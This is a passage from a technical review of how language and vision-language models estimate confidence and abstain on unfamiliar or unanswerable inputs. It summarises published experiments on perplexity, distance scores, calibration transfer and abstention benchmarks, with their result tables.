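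Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, note that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of "out-of-distribution". If a classifier was trained on film reviews, we can at least compare a new text with those reviews. This is harder for a chatbot, because its pretraining data may include much of the web, so almost any topic will appear in it somewhere, and outsiders usually can't inspect it. Whether an input counts as out-of-distribution can also depend on the stage of training. For example, trivia may be common in a model's pretraining data but absent from the examples that taught it to report its confidence.

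Most experiments avoid this problem by measuring shift relative to a smaller, known dataset, such as the one used for fine-tuning. Their results show whether a threshold or a correction carries over from one dataset to another, but not what happens on text unlike anything in the pretraining data.

### Selective prediction on mixed questions

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested a system on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. They trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a phrase in an accompanying passage. Each test mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other datasets, which included questions about news and trivia. The simplest version of the system withheld an answer when the probability of the most likely phrase was below a threshold.

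BERT was more overconfident on the unfamiliar questions than on the familiar ones. This is worse for selective prediction than equal overconfidence on all questions, which an engineer could fix by raising the threshold. Suppose answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 50% of the time on unfamiliar questions. Any single threshold will then either let through too many answers to unfamiliar questions or withhold too many answers to familiar ones.

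To correct this, Kamath and colleagues trained a small classifier, which they called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. It used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. Its training data came from SQuAD and one of the other datasets, but never from the unfamiliar dataset in the test. The table gives the share of questions the system could answer at two levels of accuracy, averaged over all 20 pairings of datasets:

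| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Highest probability, averaged over 30 dropout runs | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The figures for a perfect ranking imply that BERT answered about 60% of the questions correctly. At 80% accuracy on the answers kept, the plain probability threshold therefore kept about 64% of the right answers, and the calibrator trained on two datasets kept about 75%. At 90% accuracy, the plain threshold kept about a third of the right answers.

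Token probabilities were still useful on the mixture. When the model answered only the questions that passed a probability threshold, nearly half of the total, accuracy rose from 60% to 80%. Examples from one unfamiliar dataset also helped with a different one, so an engineer doesn't need to foresee exactly what users will ask. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run, did slightly better than the calibrator but needed 30 runs per question.

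Question-answering models often get unfamiliar questions right, so Kamath and colleagues consider it too cautious to withhold every answer to such questions.

### Which changes perplexity detects

Arora, Huang and He divide the features of a text into two groups. Semantic features help determine the right label, such as "beautifully" in a review that a classifier has to mark as positive or negative. Background features do not, such as whether the review is about a film or a book. Background features are equally probable under every label, so they cancel out of the classifier's probabilities:

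$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s(x) \mid y)\,p(y)$$

Here $\phi_s(x)$ is the semantic features of text $x$, and $y$ is the label. In theory, a classifier's confidence should therefore not change when only the background does. Perplexity should be affected by both semantic and background changes, because a language model has to predict every word.

They tested this on 14 pairs of datasets. For each pair, they fine-tuned a classifier (RoBERTa) and a language model of similar size (GPT-2) on one dataset, then measured how well the classifier's confidence and the language model's perplexity separated its texts from those of the other. AUROC in the table below therefore measures the detection of new inputs, not of errors:

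| Training data | New data | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 points |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | Sentence inference (RTE) | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 points |
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | Sentence inference (RTE) | 0.680 | 0.765 | −8.3 points |
| Five news categories | 36 other categories | 0.602 | 0.789 | Always wrong |
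| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other categories | 0.754 | 0.888 | Always wrong |

Perplexity was better than confidence at detecting a change of background in 11 of 12 pairs. Confidence was better in both pairs where the new texts belonged to categories the classifier had never seen. The classifier is always wrong on those texts because the right category isn't among its options.

Perplexity can detect unfamiliar text without detecting errors. It separated the film reviews from the unfamiliar business reviews almost perfectly, but the classifier was slightly more accurate on the business reviews. A system that withheld answers at high perplexity would therefore have withheld mostly correct ones. On the inference task, accuracy fell by 22.6 points from SNLI to RTE, so a perplexity warning would have been useful there.

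Arora and colleagues also tested challenge datasets, which other researchers had designed to expose models' weaknesses. Both methods generally failed on them. The classifiers were confident for the wrong reasons, and repeated phrases made some texts look highly probable to the language model.

They count unanswerable questions as a semantic shift, where perplexity did worse. If their result carries over to chatbots, a question's perplexity will reveal an unfamiliar style more readily than missing information. But only two of the 14 pairs tested semantic shift, and both involved sorting texts by topic.

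### Adding a measure of distance

The perplexity in those tests came from the input text. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, studied the perplexity of the output. One of their models, fine-tuned on BBC articles, wrote short summaries, and another translated English into French. They compared answer perplexity with a score that measures how far a text lies from the training data. For summaries, they computed it as follows:

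1. Run the model on 10,000 training examples and average its final-layer activations over the tokens of each reference summary. This gives one list of numbers, called an embedding, per summary.
2. Fit a multidimensional bell curve to the embeddings, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how far they spread in each direction.
3. For a new summary with embedding $w$, compute the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a given gap as larger in directions where the training data vary little:

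$$\text{MD}(w) = (w - \mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(w - \mu)$$

4. Fit another bell curve to summaries that the model wrote for a broad sample of web pages, compute the distance $\text{MD}_0$ from that, and subtract:

$$\text{RMD}(w) = \text{MD}(w) - \text{MD}_0(w)$$

A positive value means that the new summary fits the general web sample better than the training data. Suppose embeddings were single numbers, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for the training data, and a mean of 2 and a variance of 4 for the web sample. A summary with an embedding of 3 would score 9 − 0.25 = 8.75 and look unfamiliar, while one with an embedding of 0.5 would score 0.25 − 0.56 = −0.31 and look familiar. The subtraction matters because texts that are unusual by any standard lie far from both means.

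This relative distance was much better than answer perplexity at recognising summaries of unfamiliar documents:

| Source of the new documents | AUROC, answer perplexity | AUROC, relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.958 |
| 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.998 |

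Perplexity did worse than chance at identifying CNN and Daily Mail articles as unfamiliar, because the model's summaries of them tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. The translation model had the same problem with texts about law, medicine and computing. Relative distance also failed on the legal texts, but they may not be a new domain, since 48.8% of their distinct words also appeared in the training data, the largest share of any test set.

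Ren and colleagues then tested whether the scores predicted the quality of the output. Workers rated 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale from 1 to 5, and an automatic measure scored the translations. The table gives Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 when two orderings are unrelated and 1 when they agree completely. Its sign is set so that positive values mean that the score correctly predicts quality:

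| Score | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, all sources | Translations, familiar | Translations, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Relative distance of the output | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Both, added as percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |

On chat dialogues alone, the correlation for perplexity was only 0.068, so perplexity hardly distinguished good summaries from bad ones. With 100 ratings per source, chance could explain part of the drop from 0.256, but translation showed a similar, milder decline. Perplexity still had some use on mixed inputs. Its correlation across all the sources was 0.300, probably because the most unfamiliar documents tended to produce both higher perplexity and worse summaries.

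Relative distance had the opposite strengths. It helped rank outputs from different sources but was almost unrelated to the quality of summaries of BBC articles, which are all close to the training data. So adding the two scores worked better on mixed inputs than using either alone.

An engineer needs the model's activations and a sample of its training data to compute this distance. For a chatbot, the sample would have to come from a narrower dataset, such as the questions used to set a confidence threshold. The distance would then indicate only whether the threshold is likely to apply to a new question.

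### Default responses to unfamiliar inputs

Ren and colleagues report that their summarisation model, when given a CNN article, often produced "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. The model probably learned this phrase from its BBC training data and used it when it couldn't produce a real summary. Stock phrases usually have low perplexity, which may partly explain why the model's summaries of CNN articles looked so reliable by that measure.

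A chatbot could learn to abstain in a similar way. According to its title, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) attributes what models say when they lack knowledge to the unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data. The training loss may explain why. Suppose 1,000 of the fine-tuning questions are about people the base model knows nothing about, and nothing in the questions helps it predict the responses. The model then minimizes its loss by matching how often each response occurs in the group. If 700 of the responses are "I don't know", it learns to give that response a probability of about 0.7 on similar questions. If all 1,000 responses state a fact, it learns to produce a plausible fact.

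In this account, the model abstains because the question is unfamiliar, without using its confidence in any particular answer. Low confidence and abstention would still tend to occur together, but how strongly they were related would depend on the fine-tuning data. If developers fine-tuned two copies of a model on different responses to the unfamiliar examples, one might abstain and the other guess, even though both could have the same confidence when forced to answer.

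R-Tuning sets this default deliberately by training a model to say "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. But a default learned from one sort of unfamiliar question may not apply to another. For example, a model that has learned to abstain on obscure names may still answer a fluent medical question that omits the patient's weight, because nothing in the question looks unfamiliar.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

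Developers can also train a model to estimate its own chance of being right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, using ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering a question, each model had to predict the probability it would give to the correct option. The test questions came from categories absent from the training questions.

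Before training, the models' verbal confidence had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but part of the improvement may come from the change of format, because the trained estimates came from an extra output attached to the network rather than a number the model wrote.

The researchers then compared the estimates with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's answers are on one option:

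$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln M}$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. The entropy is about 0.17, so the consistency is 1 − 0.17/1.39, or 0.88. If the favoured option is right, the model's accuracy is 0.97. If it is wrong, the accuracy is 0.01, but the consistency is still 0.88.

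When the test topics differed from the training topics, the trained estimates correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For example, Qwen3.5-9B was trained on questions from some branches of medicine and tested on others. Its estimates correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy.

The difference comes mainly from confident errors. The estimates were close to the model's real accuracy on questions where it strongly favoured the right option, but far too high on many where it strongly favoured a wrong one. No estimate was below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess among four options, although the real accuracy was often near zero. A threshold would therefore miss many questions that the model reliably got wrong, though it would catch those on which the model was undecided.

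The result was reversed for arithmetic, where the same model's estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test questions were much closer to the training questions, and their difficulty fell between levels the model had trained on. The model had probably learned which calculations it tended to get wrong. Across all ten models, those trained on arithmetic gave estimates that followed accuracy on other arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions.

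Yax and colleagues also measured how far each test question lay from the 100 most similar training questions. As this distance grew, the estimates increasingly followed consistency instead of accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains only about a quarter of the variation.

A correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on new medical topics is still high, so these estimates transferred to a useful extent. But they did so mostly by tracking consistency, which anyone with access to the option probabilities can compute without training the model. The ability to tell which confident answers were wrong was largely limited to questions similar to the training questions. The P(IK) estimates of Kadavath and colleagues transferred unevenly in much the same way.

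### From mathematics to trivia

The best evidence that confidence can transfer to unfamiliar inputs comes from models that reason before answering. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state their confidence before and after reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and accurate confidence. The confidence stated before reasoning had to match the share of sampled responses to the question that were correct, and the confidence stated afterward had to match whether the particular answer was correct. All 30,000 training questions were mathematics problems with numerical answers.

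The researchers then tested the confidence stated after reasoning on three other datasets: GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. In each cell, the left-hand figure is for the model before this training and the right-hand figure is for the same model afterwards:

| Test | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
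| Mathematics | 0.208 / 0.028 | 0.644 / 0.806 | 0.137 / 0.022 | 0.609 / 0.797 |
| GPQA | 0.419 / 0.093 | 0.584 / 0.585 | 0.248 / 0.025 | 0.626 / 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 / 0.082 | 0.763 / 0.809 | 0.298 / 0.111 | 0.597 / 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 / 0.296 | 0.592 / 0.669 | 0.887 / 0.399 | 0.583 / 0.673 |

Rewarding the 30-billion-parameter model for accurate confidence on mathematics alone also made its confidence much better at separating right from wrong answers to trivia questions, raising AUROC from 0.597 to 0.857. When the researchers rewarded only right answers, AUROC on the same questions fell to 0.509, close to chance, so extra practice at mathematics does not explain the improvement.

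Training cut the smaller model's ECE on GPQA by more than three-quarters but hardly changed its AUROC. The model's Brier score was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have scored by giving every answer a confidence of 38%, its overall accuracy. The training mostly lowered the model's confidence to a more realistic level, which doesn't help a user decide which answers to discard.

SimpleQA was harder still, and both models answered only about 5% of the questions correctly. The larger model's ECE was 0.399, so if it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 45%. A threshold of 0.5 chosen on mathematics problems could therefore let through many answers that were almost certain to be wrong.

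Finlay and colleagues did not compare stated confidence with output consistency, so it is unclear whether their models learned to recognise confident errors. The models may instead have learned to report how consistent their answers were likely to be, which would help more on questions where wrong answers vary from one attempt to the next. The results also concern verbal confidence, so they don't show that token probabilities from these models would transfer equally well.

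### Corrections that do not carry over

Token probabilities need no labelled data, but an engineer who wants calibrated confidence usually has to fit a correction, and that correction can fail on new inputs. Zollo and colleagues tested this with the recalibration method that uses agreement between two sampled responses. They fitted the correction on one group of languages and tested it on another, using mathematics problems in eight languages. They also fitted it on one mathematics dataset and tested it on the other, and did the same among three question-answering datasets. The ECE values were as follows:

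| Confidence score | New languages | New mathematics dataset | New question-answering dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probability, corrected | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Score learned from activations, corrected | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement across 100 responses | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

The correction still helped across languages and question-answering datasets, but it made the token probabilities less well calibrated when transferred between mathematics datasets. Its average ECE on mathematics was 0.045 when it was fitted and tested on the same dataset, and 0.140 after transfer. One of the mathematics datasets, GSM8K, consists of grade-school problems, so a given token probability may correspond to a high success rate there and a much lower one on the other dataset.

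Applying a correction of this kind to the wrong dataset makes the confidence values inaccurate but never reverses the order of two answers. A fixed confidence threshold can therefore fail badly even when the ranking is as good as before. Conformal guarantees can fail on new inputs for a related reason.

The language test used only languages that are common online: English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Arabic and Indonesian. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the signals would work in a language that the model has rarely seen.

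Some apparent effects of shift are due to difficulty. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama3-8B, after ordinary fine-tuning on the science questions in ARC-Easy, had an ECE of 6.5% on other questions of the same kind and 18.3% on the harder ARC-Challenge. When the model was fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge itself, its ECE there was still 17.2%, so most of the increase came from the harder questions. A model that is nearly always confident has a higher ECE wherever it makes more mistakes.

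The paper's own method keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions close to those of an earlier, better-calibrated version. Its calibration worsened under shift, with ECE on ARC-Challenge rising from 3.6% when the model trained on that dataset to 9.3% when it trained on ARC-Easy. The higher figure was still about half the ECE of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Which errors each signal catches

A score can only catch an error that changes what the score measures. The table applies this to four kinds of error. "Distance" means distance from a known dataset, and "trained confidence" means an estimate that a model learned from questions with known answers:

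| Error | Token probability or agreement | Distance | Trained confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model guesses among many options | Usually caught | Caught only if the input looks new | Usually caught |
| It confidently repeats a common mistake on a familiar topic | Missed | Missed | Caught if the training questions were similar |
| It is confidently wrong on a new topic | Missed | Caught, along with many right answers | Mostly missed |
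| The right answer has changed since training | Missed if the model is confident | Missed | Missed if the model is confident |

Distance from the training data is the only one of these signals likely to flag a confident error on a new topic, but it would also flag correct answers on that topic. Withholding answers on all unfamiliar inputs would have made little sense for the film-review classifier, which was slightly more accurate on business reviews. It would have worked better for the summarisation model, which tended to produce worse summaries of its most unfamiliar inputs. An engineer needs some labelled examples from outside the original dataset to tell whether unfamiliar inputs lead to more errors. The results of Kamath and colleagues suggest that these examples can help even if they come from a different new domain than the one the model will face.

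These experiments all tested confidence scores or selective prediction, and none let the model itself abstain. They show that token probabilities often still help predict errors on new inputs, but not that models still use them to decide when to abstain. The closest evidence on the models' own behaviour is from AbstentionBench, where abstention rates differed widely between datasets. Those datasets differed in what kind of information was missing as well as in how familiar it looked, so distribution shift alone may not explain the differences. Isolating the effect of shift would require comparing how often a model abstains on familiar and unfamiliar questions for which its forced answers have the same confidence and accuracy.

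## Images: classifiers, image likelihoods and vision-language models

A question about a photograph can be clear and familiar even when the photograph is too blurred, too dark or taken from too far away to answer it. Perplexity can't measure this directly, because most models that answer questions about images assign probabilities only to text. The measure used instead depends on the kind of model.

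### What stands in for perplexity

An image classifier uses a softmax, as a language model does, but over a fixed set of categories. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to its most likely category, and the reciprocal of that confidence corresponds to answer perplexity. The classifier does not assign a probability to the image itself.

A generative image model does give the image a probability (or, in some designs, a probability density), called its likelihood. Researchers often report this in bits per dimension:

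$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x)$$

where $x$ is the image and $D$ is the number of values that describe it, three per pixel for a colour photograph. Two raised to this power is the perplexity per value, so 3 bits per dimension corresponds to a perplexity of 8. This is the closest counterpart of input perplexity.

A typical vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, has no such figure. An encoder converts the image into lists of numbers, and the language model receives these as context along with the question. A blurred photograph therefore has no input perplexity. It can only change the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. For a fixed answer of $n$ tokens to a question $q$, the effect of replacing an image $I$ with a damaged copy $I'$ is

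$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(\text{token}_i \mid I, q, \text{earlier tokens})}{p(\text{token}_i \mid I', q, \text{earlier tokens})}$$

which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answer perplexities. Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 0.9 when asked about a car in a sharp photograph and 0.3 when the photograph is blurred. The perplexity rises from 1.11 to 3.33, and $d$ is 1.10. If the question is about the colour of a banana, "yellow" might keep a probability of 0.95 however bad the photograph is, because the model doesn't need the image to guess it.

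### Classifiers on damaged images

Researchers first used classifiers to study how damaged images affect a model's confidence. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared methods of estimating uncertainty on increasingly corrupted test images and found that calibration worsened as corruption increased. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, summarises their result: corrections fitted after training were insufficient, while ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, stayed calibrated.

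A temperature fitted on sharp images can leave a classifier overconfident on blurred ones, much as corrections for language models can fail on new datasets. By contrast, the members of an ensemble can predict different classes for a damaged image even when each is confident, and averaging their predictions then lowers the confidence.

Matthias Minderer and colleagues reported in 2021 that recent classifier designs were better calibrated than older ones and lost less of their calibration under distribution shift. Higher accuracy therefore does not inevitably bring the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found in 2017.

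An ensemble of large models is expensive to train. Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, tested a cheaper method on models that answer a question about an image by choosing from 3,129 fixed answers, which makes them classifiers with a question as extra input. Ordinary training finds one value for each of a network's weights. Variational training finds a mean and a variance for each, and so describes a whole range of plausible networks. The software draws 64 networks from this range, runs them all, and scores the leading answer by

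$$g = \bar{\mu} - \bar{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the answer's average probability and $\bar{\sigma}$ its standard deviation across the 64 networks. An answer with an average of 0.9 scores 0.88 if the standard deviation is 0.02, but only 0.7 if it is 0.2.

The table gives results for the largest model, BEiT-3 large, on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. Coverage is the share of questions the system can answer while keeping errors below the stated share of its answers:

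| Training and number of runs | Accuracy | ECE | Coverage at 1% risk | Coverage at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one run | 78.59% | 0.039 | 32.15% | 63.19% |
| Ordinary, 64 runs with dropout | 78.41% | 0.018 | 34.52% | 63.00% |
| Variational, one run with the mean weights | 78.96% | 0.035 | 35.35% | 64.83% |
| Variational, 64 runs | 78.89% | 0.018 | 37.05% | 64.68% |

Accuracy barely changed, so the gain in coverage at 1% risk came almost entirely from better ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Subtracting the standard deviation contributed only about one percentage point. A single run achieved more than half of the gain, but on a test of reasoning about pairs of images, it lowered the same model's coverage at 1% risk from 41% to 31%.

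A perfect ranking would have let the system answer about 79% of the questions at 1% risk, so even the best version withheld more than half of its right answers. When Wieczorek and colleagues mixed in harder questions from another dataset, coverage fell by about the same number of percentage points with either kind of training. The two datasets draw on the same collection of photographs, so this tested unfamiliar questions but not unfamiliar images.

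### When foreign images look more likely

A generative image model might help flag photographs unlike those a classifier has seen by giving them low likelihood, but it can instead give them higher likelihood than familiar ones. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

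One explanation is that the house-number images vary less. A toy model shows how this works. Suppose every value in a training image is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the image model has learned this perfectly. For images with the same mean and a variance of $s^2$, the average log-likelihood per value is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2$$

The log-likelihood is −1.42 for the training images and −1.04 for foreign images with a variance of 0.25, so the foreign images are more likely under the model. A model trained on the less varied images ranks the two sets correctly, with −0.73 for its training images and −2.23 for the more varied ones.

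A model can also assign high likelihood to an image it would almost never produce. In the toy model, the most likely image is a uniform one with every value at 0. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and the sum of their squares in a random draw is almost always near 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. The sum is 0 for the uniform image and about 768 for the foreign ones. A test that rejects unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones would reject both kinds of image, though real datasets may overlap far more than these.

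A related explanation is image complexity. A model can predict most pixels in a smooth image from their neighbours, whatever the image shows, so the image gets a high likelihood, just as repetitive text gets a low perplexity. One proposed correction subtracts the score that a general-purpose model or a file-compression program would give the same image, leaving what is specific to the training data. The relative distance that Ren, Luo and colleagues computed for summaries uses the same idea.

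Blurring makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so it usually raises an image's likelihood, even though fewer questions can be answered from the blurred version. A corrected likelihood would at best indicate how unusual the photograph is. If a user asks for the number on a distant billboard in an ordinary, sharp street scene, it would not show whether the number is legible.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

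To test whether a vision-language model abstains, researchers need questions that can't be answered from the image. They often create these by editing images, and the edits can leave traces. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) looked for such traces in three older benchmarks. They trained small classifiers to predict whether a question was answerable when given only the image or only the question.

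One part of the TUBench benchmark makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. The image alone was enough for 99.67% accuracy on this part. A model could score almost perfectly by abstaining whenever a table had a gap, without checking whether the question needed the missing cell. In another benchmark, MM-UPD, the image alone gave 74.7% accuracy on questions paired with the wrong pictures. The question and its options gave 99.84% on questions with the correct option removed.

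These classifiers learned from labelled examples, so a model tested on the benchmark without such training may not exploit the trace. The risk is greater when developers train models on this kind of data, because the models can learn to recognise the editing instead of the missing evidence.

He and Chen therefore built VAD-R, a benchmark of 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable. In about half of the unanswerable cases, the relevant detail is too small or lacks resolution, and in 44% something hides it (a question can have several causes). One language model wrote the questions and another checked that the unanswerable ones really were. A human expert audited 100 of them and confirmed 93. On the 300 test questions, a classifier given only the image or only the question did not beat chance. The question-only result is partly by design, because He and Chen had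 discarded questions whose wording gave a similar classifier too much help.

### Answering directly and judging answerability

The most striking result from VAD-R comes from questioning the same models in two ways. In the direct condition, a model received only the photograph and the question, and another language model judged whether the response had declined to answer for lack of evidence. In the judgment condition, the prompt began, "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" The model had to reply with only "yes" or "no", without answering the question itself, and a "no" counted as an abstention.

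The table gives averages for eight open models, from the Qwen, LLaVA, InternVL and mPLUG families, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini:

| Models | Condition | Abstained, unanswerable questions | Abstained, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | Direct | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| Eight open models | Judgment | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Three closed models | Direct | 16.3% | 2.0% |
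| Three closed models | Judgment | 94.9% | 31.6% |

Some of the high rates in the judgment condition came from needless abstention. Claude Haiku 4.5 replied "no" to 98.7% of the unanswerable questions, but also to 61.6% of the answerable ones.

He and Chen interpret the gap as a disconnect between what the models represent internally and what they do. A single direction in the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-3B separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.92 in the judgment condition and 0.90 in the direct condition. Yet in the direct condition, the model abstained on only 13% of the unanswerable questions. Text-only models show a similar gap between internal signals and abstention.

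A stricter threshold could produce the same figures, however. Suppose an internal score for missing evidence has bell-shaped distributions of equal width for the two kinds of question. Take the threshold that catches 78% of the unanswerable questions and 22.8% of the answerable ones, and raise it until it catches only 11.4% of the unanswerable ones. It would then catch about 0.3% of the answerable ones, or less than one of the 150 in the test. That is nearly what the open models did in the direct condition. On this reading, missing evidence does affect direct answers, but the models decline only when the evidence is very plainly missing. (The calculation uses averages over eight rather different models, so it shows only that the explanation is possible.)

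Abstention in the direct condition also depended on the type of question. Every model abstained on fewer than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions. Four Qwen models abstained on 67% to 71% of the unanswerable questions about where something was, though there were only 24 of these. Models may have abstained so much less often on counting questions because a plausible number is easy to produce for any photograph of a crowd or a shelf.

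### Blurred, darkened and masked images

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, damaged images far more severely. They took answerable questions from two benchmarks, one of university-level exam questions with figures and one of questions about long documents, and made about half of them unanswerable. They blurred some figures heavily, darkened some by dividing every pixel value by 15, and covered some with black bars. In others, they hid at least 70% of the picture behind black rectangles. In the documents, they hid pages or altered numbers. For some questions, they left the image alone and rewrote the text.

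They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, all of which have newer successors. The ordinary prompt did not mention abstaining. A second version added a warning that the user would be "imprisoned and fined" for mistakes, and told the model to say "I Don't Know" if it was unsure. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

| Model | Exam questions, ordinary prompt | Exam questions, warning | Documents, ordinary prompt | Documents, warning |
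|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 41.7% | 17.0% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 37.2% | 2.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 4.0% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 37.9% |

With the warning, the share of answerable questions that a model got right fell by at most 6.5 percentage points, and for Qwen on documents it rose slightly. The models could therefore distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions to some extent, but they rarely did so under the ordinary prompt. The way the benchmark was built also suggests this. Madhusudhan and colleagues kept a damaged item if two vision-language models judged it unanswerable, and sent disagreements to human reviewers. Those two models came from the same families as the ones that later answered nearly every question.

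A more detailed breakdown covers only Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the warning and an instruction to reason step by step:

| What the researchers changed | Unanswerable questions | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Exam figure: masked or cropped | 80 | 26.2% |
| Exam figure: blurred, darkened or behind bars | 60 | 43.3% |
| Exam question: made ambiguous or contradictory | 48 | 45.8% |
| Exam question: asks for something the image can't show | 65 | 78.5% |
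| Document: contradictory note added | 85 | 37.6% |
| Document: evidence hidden or blurred | 354 | 86.4% |

According to Madhusudhan and colleagues, models abstain when the input makes the problem explicit and try to recover an answer when evidence is present but damaged. This explanation fits the results for the rewritten questions and the contradictory notes. It fits the masked figures less well, because the model abstained on only about a quarter of them even though black rectangles obviously covered most of the picture. The exam questions, unlike the documents, came with answer choices, so the model may have guessed from those.

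Adding a second model to check the first one's answer also raised abstention, but made the system much less accurate on answerable questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles and no warning, abstention on the unanswerable exam questions reached 83%, while accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 61% to 38%. Letting the two models discuss the answer for up to three rounds did no better overall than a single check.

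### Token probabilities when the evidence is poor

If missing visual evidence shows in the answer's token probabilities, those probabilities should separate answerable from unanswerable questions. He and Chen tested several scores on VAD-R with two Qwen2.5-VL models. One score was the quantity $d$ defined above, averaged over five patterns of random noise added to the photograph. An answer that the model read off the image should lose probability when noise hides the image, while a guess from habit should not. The AUROC values were as follows:

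| Score | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the answer's log-probability under noise | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| Semantic entropy over ten answers | 0.694 | 0.693 |
| Classifier trained on the logits of the first token | 0.907 | 0.958 |

The drop under noise was nearly useless. Semantic entropy did moderately well, as it often does on text. The trained classifier did best by a wide margin, using only the scores from which the model computes its token probabilities. Those scores therefore contained a good deal of information about missing evidence. Perplexity discards most of it because it uses only the chosen token's probability.

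The classifier needed labelled examples from VAD-R, and what it learned did not transfer. With the smaller model, its AUROC fell to 0.571 on the TUBench benchmark and 0.556 on UNK-VQA. Semantic entropy scored lower on both, at 0.535 and 0.513. The comparison did not include the plain perplexity of the answer.

The exam and document questions are the closest to a test of the whole chain, because Madhusudhan and colleagues recorded both abstention and a token-probability score on damaged images. For Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, the only model whose probabilities they could read, they withheld answers whose highest softmax probability fell below a threshold. They report an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.48 to 0.51, which they describe as barely better than random. The threshold that scored best on their summary measure withheld every answer.

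Both figures look worse than they are. An uninformative score gives an area equal to the model's overall error rate, which need not be 0.50. The paper's summary measure also counts every abstention on an answerable question as an error, even if the model would have answered it wrongly. By the paper's formula, abstaining at random on the exam questions would get about −0.23, although the paper lists it as 0. A weakly informative score could easily do worse than abstaining on every question.

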